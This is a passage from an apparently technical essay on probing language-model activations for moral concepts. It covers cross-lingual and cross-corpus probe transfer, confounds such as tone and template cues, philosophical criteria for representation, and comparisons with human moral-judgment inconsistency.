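When moral scores in two languages correlate at 0.95, the verdicts differ on 10% of acts. At 0.81 they differ on 20%, even though most of the moral ordering is shared. Most of these differences involve acts close to the cutoff, so they should be rarer on clear-cut scenarios like those in ETHICS than on dilemmas.

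The verdict also depends on what happens after the model has read the scenario. Farid and colleagues used the target language for both the whole prompt and the model's reasoning, so the language of either the scenario or the reasoning could have changed the answer. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) separates the two effects in moral judgment, because earlier multilingual work had rarely tested whether the language of the reasoning has an effect of its own. The same paper cites research showing that bilingual people often make more utilitarian choices when a dilemma is in their foreign language, even though their moral concepts presumably stay the same.

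These studies don't show that a shared direction and different verdicts coexist in any one model, because Xu, Dong and colleagues tested older models on pairs of sentences, while Farid and colleagues tested newer ones on single scenarios. A researcher could connect the two results by training a verdict probe in English and applying it to the translated scenarios, reading the activation before the model starts to reason. When the model's verdict differs between two languages, different probe scores would mean the difference arises while the model reads the scenario, and matching scores would mean it arises later, during the reasoning or the choice of an answer.

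### Telling a cultural difference from a failed probe

Xu, Dong and colleagues suggest that an English direction's mistakes in another language may reveal different values. Their data can't show this, because every label comes from English. If Swahili speakers saw an act differently from English speakers, and the model represented the Swahili speakers' view, the test would count that as an error. Skórski says his own study lacks the new labels from native speakers that are needed.

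With such labels, the two explanations predict different patterns of error. Suppose that English and Chinese speakers judge 1,000 acts and disagree about 100 of them, and that an English probe applied to the Chinese text makes 100 errors by the English labels. If the probe is just less reliable in Chinese, its errors should be spread evenly over all the acts, with only about 10 on the disputed ones. If the model's Chinese representations reflect Chinese speakers' judgments, most of the errors should be on the disputed acts.

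Disputed acts may also be borderline ones, on which any probe makes more mistakes. The comparison group should therefore consist of acts that divide English speakers just as closely but on which the majorities in both languages agree. Errors that were common on the disputed acts and rare in this group would be good evidence of a cultural difference inside the model. Running the English probe on the original English text would also help, because any errors it repeated there would have nothing to do with Chinese.

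## What failed or successful transfer says about the concept

A moral probe can fail on new text even if the model has a stable moral concept, because a probe trained on one corpus may pick up other features of that corpus along with the concept. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. A toy example shows how far the score can fall while the model's representation of good and bad stays the same.

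### A model with two numbers

Suppose a model's activation for each act has two numbers. The first is moral valence, m, which is 1 for a good act and −1 for a bad one. The second responds to a cue in the template, such as a stock phrase. In the training corpus the cue always matches the label, so the activation is (m, 3m). A difference of averages and logistic regression both give the direction (1, 3), so an act's score is its first number plus three times its second. Good acts score 10, bad acts score −10, and the cutoff is 0.

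The researcher then tests the probe on new corpora in which half of the acts are good:

| Second number in the new corpus | Score of a good act | Score of a bad act | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for every act (no cue) | 1 | −1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 for every act (constant cue) | 4 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| −3 for good acts, 3 for bad acts (reversed cue) | −8 | 8 | 0% | 0 |

The first number is intact in every row. This model has exactly one good/bad dimension, yet accuracy ranges from 0% to 100%, whereas Xu and colleagues expected a single such dimension to produce uniform transfer.

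Noise makes even the first row worse. If both numbers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probe still gets almost every training act right, but its accuracy on the corpus without the cue falls to 74% because it triples the noise in the second number, which no longer carries any signal. A probe that used only the first number would get 98%.

Transfer in this example also depends on which corpus the probe is trained on. A probe trained on the corpus without the cue learns the direction (1, 0) and gets 98% on both corpora. The two transfer accuracies differ by 24 points, about the size of the English–Chinese asymmetries that Hu and colleagues attributed to culture.

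### Five explanations for a failed transfer

When a probe fails to transfer, the model may have no shared concept. It might represent the labels differently in each corpus, or not represent them at all in the new one. The first check is to refit the probe on the new corpus. If the refitted probe also fails, a linear probe can't find the information there, and the original training corpus doesn't explain the failure. If it succeeds, the model has some information about the labels, although this could be a cue specific to the new corpus.

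Comparing the old and new directions doesn't settle the matter. Reblitz-Richardson computed foundation directions in OLMo-2 7B once from his own sentences and once from 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. The two directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within one dataset were more alike, with an average cosine of about 0.4 or more.

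This could mean that the datasets share little moral content, but the method could also explain it. Five vignettes per foundation give very noisy directions, and subtracting the same neutral baseline from every foundation in a dataset makes those directions more alike. Scoring the vignettes with the directions from the study's own sentences would test this more directly.

Another explanation is that the probe's direction mixes the concept with a cue, as in the toy example. Training on several corpora at once can separate the two. If the researcher adds an equally large corpus with the cue reversed, the difference of averages becomes (1, 0) and the cue drops out. Adding an equally large corpus without the cue gives (1, 1.5), which still contains half of the cue. Logistic regression with a very light penalty would remove nearly all of the cue in both cases.

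A probe's success on all its training corpora doesn't prove that the model uses the same concept in each. Suppose the activations are (m, 0) in one corpus and (0, m) in another, where m is 1 for right acts and -1 for wrong ones. The direction (1, 1) classifies both perfectly, although each corpus encodes m along a different direction. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so many such combinations are possible. To be evidence of a shared concept, the probe therefore also has to work on a corpus left out of its training.

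Reblitz-Richardson found signs of mixing when he trained 15 more probes on dilemmas, one for each pair of foundations. The directions of these probes clustered apart from the six foundation directions. When he kept only the part of each direction in the space spanned by the foundation directions, the separation disappeared, and the sanctity direction grouped with the directions for dilemmas about sanctity. This step discards about 90% of each dilemma direction, and much of the discarded part probably reflects the difference between narratives and plain statements.

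A shifted threshold is easier to detect, because ranking measures such as AUROC do not depend on the cutoff. The researcher can then recentre the scores by subtracting their average in the new corpus. In the second row of the table, this turns 4 and 2 into 1 and −1, and accuracy returns to 100%. Recentring needs no labels, but it assumes that the balance of good and bad acts is known. If 90% of the acts were bad, the average would be 2.2, which is so close to the bad acts' score of 2 that a little noise would put many of them on the wrong side.

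Reblitz-Richardson's foundation probes did worse on dilemmas than on plain sentences, mostly because the thresholds shifted. The probes still ranked pairs almost as well, with the share ranked correctly falling by less than 4 points on average.

The labels may also mean different things, as they do across the parts of ETHICS. The first test should therefore be to have the same people label acts from both corpora, using the same question. If the new corpus's labels record whether a trait fits a behaviour, they may be unrelated to m. If they are, recentring can't help, refitting finds a different property, and training on both corpora teaches the probe two tasks at once.

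Finally, the representation may change with context. In an opposite-day context, the ethics direction that Lampinen and colleagues found ranked wrong answers above right ones. In the toy example, this could mean that only the cue flips, so (m, 3m) becomes (m, −3m), or that the moral number flips too, so it becomes (−m, −3m). The original probe gets 0% in both cases.

Fitting a probe on equal numbers of examples from both contexts distinguishes the two cases. If only the cue flips, the direction (1, 0) works in both contexts. If both numbers flip, the good and bad acts have the same average and no single direction can work. A more complex probe could still recover the labels by also using the context, so the failure of a single direction wouldn't show that the information is gone.

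### Good transfer from a shared confound

The toy example can also produce a misleading success. Suppose the model doesn't represent moral valence in the new corpus, but the cue still matches the label. The activation is (0, 3m), the scores are 9 and −9, and the probe is 100% accurate.

Something similar happened with probes for truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks on LLaMA 30B's activations for true and false statements. They used seven datasets, on topics such as animals, cities and companies, and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, but the highest figure was for the capitals dataset, which overlaps heavily with the cities one.

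The probes were only 37–41% accurate on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They were about 82% accurate on the unnegated facts, so a probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%. The probes seem to have responded to negation, but far too weakly. Adding the unnegated facts and 550 labelled, negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

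Changing the topic had not exposed the problem because hardly any statements in the original datasets contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe could detect instead of truth in such data, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". They compare this to a classifier trained only on images of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal.

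A moral probe could similarly learn "wrong and upsetting" or "wrong and illegal". It also has a problem that truth probes mostly avoid. Researchers can use false statements that many people believe to test whether a truth probe tracks truth or popular belief. But moral labels come from annotators, so a test set with these labels can't separate what is wrong from what the annotators consider wrong. It can only separate the annotators' judgments from other things, such as tone, law or another group's judgments.

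Tone is the most likely confound. Suppose that unpleasant wording goes with the "wrong" label for 90% of acts in both corpora. A probe that tracks tone perfectly and ignores morality would get 90% accuracy on each, so it would appear to transfer with no loss. But it would misclassify every act in the 10% where tone and label conflict. Reporting accuracy separately for these acts would reveal the problem, and researchers can write more of them to get a large enough sample.

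Moral probes that share a set of neutral sentences could also look alike, and perhaps transfer, because they all detect departures from that set. Reblitz-Richardson's directions for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and formality, were almost unrelated when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences. When he contrasted all six with the same 40 neutral statements, the mean cosine between their directions rose to 0.53, about twice the mean for his moral-foundation directions.

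Prompts can have the same effect. Liga and colleagues found features that respond mostly to the word "morally". In Llama-3.2-1B, the average activation of these features on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced that word. A detector built from them could transfer well between moral corpora as long as the moral prompts kept the same ending.

To rule out these explanations, a researcher would have to match each moral sentence with its own neutral sentence and change the prompt between training and test. They should also run the same transfer test on a sentiment probe and on the word-count classifier that Reblitz-Richardson used.

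### Philosophical standards for a representation

How much transfer matters depends on what counts as representing something. In one philosophical tradition, to represent something is roughly to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that probes are relevant on this view because they measure what information the activations carry. By this standard, a model could represent wrongness in two corpora even if each corpus needed its own probe.

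The same activations carry information about many things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for dogs or cat-shaped things. For moral probes, the question is what makes a direction stand for wrongness rather than unpleasantness. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests looking at which other parts of the model use the information, and for what.

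Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into tests. She proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property:

- **Information:** a probe can predict the property on unseen examples.
- **Use:** the model relies on that information for its task, so removing it makes the output worse.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can get the property wrong, in which case correcting them should improve the output.

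None of these criteria requires transfer. Harding defines a representation relative to a task and its set of inputs, so a probe that works only on short vignettes may have found a representation that the model uses only for short vignettes.

Steering can provide evidence about the criterion of use, but the toy example shows why simple steering tests can mislead. Suppose the model bases its verdict only on the first number. Adding (2, 6), twice the probe's direction, turns the bad act (−1, −3) into (1, 3) and flips the verdict, even though that direction consists mostly of the cue.

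Removing the direction can mislead in the opposite way. In the corpus without the cue, removal changes the bad act from (−1, 0) to (−0.9, 0.3), so the verdict barely changes even though the model relies entirely on the moral number.

Harding's test is stricter because it requires the intervention to make every plausible successful probe for the property less certain, while leaving probes for other properties nearly unchanged. Researchers can approximate this by training several probes and comparing the effects with those of random interventions of the same size. The output also has to worsen in the expected way. For a moral direction, the model's answers about whether an act is acceptable should become less certain. A shift toward answer B or worse English alone would not be evidence of a moral representation.

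Reblitz-Richardson's steering results, which he calls preliminary, don't yet meet this standard. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing a foundation's direction affected text about that foundation more than other text, and adding it had a larger effect at higher strengths. But he did not compare these effects with those of random directions, and the largest ones came at strengths outside the activations' normal range.

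Liga and colleagues came closer because their pairs separate morality from other norms. Their results also depend heavily on the choice of controls. In Llama-3.2-1B, copying an attention head's output from one prompt of a pair to the other had an average effect 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on the original controls, which used different prompts and answer words. When the controls were pairs about other norms in the same "is morally" prompt, the ratio was only 1.03, so the effect no longer appeared specific to morality.

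By Harding's standard, the direction that moved moral and other judgments alike is better described as representing good and bad in general than moral valence. When researchers can't separate two properties even with careful controls, she allows that it may be indeterminate which one the model represents.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to information and use but drops the misrepresentation criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a model's successes and failures. Dropping it would make moral representations easier to test, because researchers have no agreed verdict towards which to correct the activation when an act is contested.

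Even a direction that met all three criteria might not reveal the model's goals. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that probing suits belief-like states but does not obviously extend to goals. For example, a moral probe could show that a model classifies theft as wrong and uses that classification to answer questions, without showing whether the model would avoid helping a thief.

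### Uniformity and its limits

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four standards for calling a representation belief-like. Here they are with possible moral counterparts:

| Standard | What it requires of a belief | Moral counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | It is mostly true where the model should know the answer | The probe gets clear-cut acts right |
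| Coherence | It stays consistent under rewording and logical combination | A paraphrase gets the same score, and "not wrong" gets the opposite verdict to "wrong" |
| Uniformity | The same decoding method works across subjects | One direction works for theft, insults and unfair pay |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it alters verdicts and advice as expected |

Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief representations (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) all come in degrees. The uniformity standard makes transfer across subjects part of the test, which Harding's criteria don't. If a model stores truth along the same line for every subject but flips its sign for some, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as a different decoding method. By this standard, a moral probe that separates a new corpus perfectly but with the labels reversed has failed to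 transfer, even though the model's activations still contain the information needed to classify it.

They defend uniformity on practical grounds, since a uniform representation lets people read the model's beliefs in subjects where they have no labels. Someone using a moral probe as a monitor would want the same thing. A model that tracked truth differently in different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense, but not a single representation of them. So a failed transfer may show that the probe is of little practical use without showing that the model lacks the concept.

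What counts as uniform also depends on the available methods. If researchers knew that longer texts lower every score by a predictable amount, they could adjust the cutoff with a formula and still be using one method. Picking a new cutoff or sign for each corpus after looking at its labels would not count as one method, because those choices would give no guidance on the next corpus.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable beliefs must be over a conversation, so their standards don't settle whether the reversal on opposite day counts against a model.

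The standard also assumes a single property to find. This is reasonable for truth, but moral philosophers disagree about whether wrongness is one property or several. If care and fairness are separate concerns, a model could represent both well without having a single direction that covers them. A better test for such a model would be to check whether a fairness direction works on new texts about fairness.

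### Human judgments as a benchmark

People's moral judgments also depend on things that should be irrelevant. *Moral judgment reloaded* describes earlier research in which people leaned towards inaction when a dilemma used the word "kill" and towards action when it emphasised "save". Its own dilemmas therefore use both words in the description and neither in the question.

The order in which people receive information also affects their moral judgments. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* discusses studies in which people judged the same scenario differently depending on which other scenarios they had read first. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* reports that when people learned about someone's intention and the resulting harm in different orders, they gave more weight to whichever came later.

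The evidence on language mostly comes from two dilemmas in which killing one person saves five. In the trolley dilemma, someone diverts a trolley with a switch, and in the footbridge dilemma, someone pushes a bystander in front of it. *Your Morals Depend on Language* reports that people make systematically different judgments in a foreign language than in their own. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) found that a foreign language made people more willing to approve of pushing the bystander but did not affect their judgments about the switch.

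Geipel and colleagues found that people felt weaker emotions in a foreign language in both dilemmas, but this did not account for the change in judgment, contrary to a popular explanation. In further scenarios, language affected judgments when the action broke a social or moral norm. The researchers suggest that people have less access to their knowledge of norms in a foreign language. If so, people still know the norms, and the language affects only how easily they can apply them.

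Poor understanding may also contribute. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, studied Russian speakers who judged dilemmas in English and found that proficiency and comprehension mattered. Models have a similar problem when they do worse in languages they saw little of in training. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* extends the effect to regional languages, as its title indicates, so language may matter even when it isn't foreign.

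These human effects are modest, however. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a meta-analysis that found the foreign-language effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, such as the footbridge dilemma. Even in those dilemmas, the effect was below the usual benchmark for a small effect.

Human inconsistency therefore justifies tolerating some variation in a probe's results on difficult dilemmas, but little on clear-cut acts. For example, annotators in India mostly agreed with the original ETHICS commonsense labels. If a probe's accuracy drops from 95% to near chance on acts this clear, human inconsistency can't explain the drop, although a shifted threshold or a change in the labels might.

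Human studies also differ from probing studies by measuring verdicts rather than internal states. Someone who approves of pushing the bystander in English but not in Italian gives inconsistent answers, but few people would conclude that she has no concept of wrongness. She can still explain what is wrong with theft, apologise for a lie and notice that her answers conflict. We don't expect the same pattern of brain activity in all of these activities, so it would be odd to require a single direction in a model before saying that the model has a moral concept.

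The fairest comparison is to give the same reworded dilemmas to people and to the model, compare how often each changes its verdict, and then compare the model's verdicts with the probe's output. If rewording changes 12% of the model's verdicts but 30% of the probe's classifications, then for at least 18% of the dilemmas the classification changed while the verdict stayed the same, which counts against the probe and not the model.
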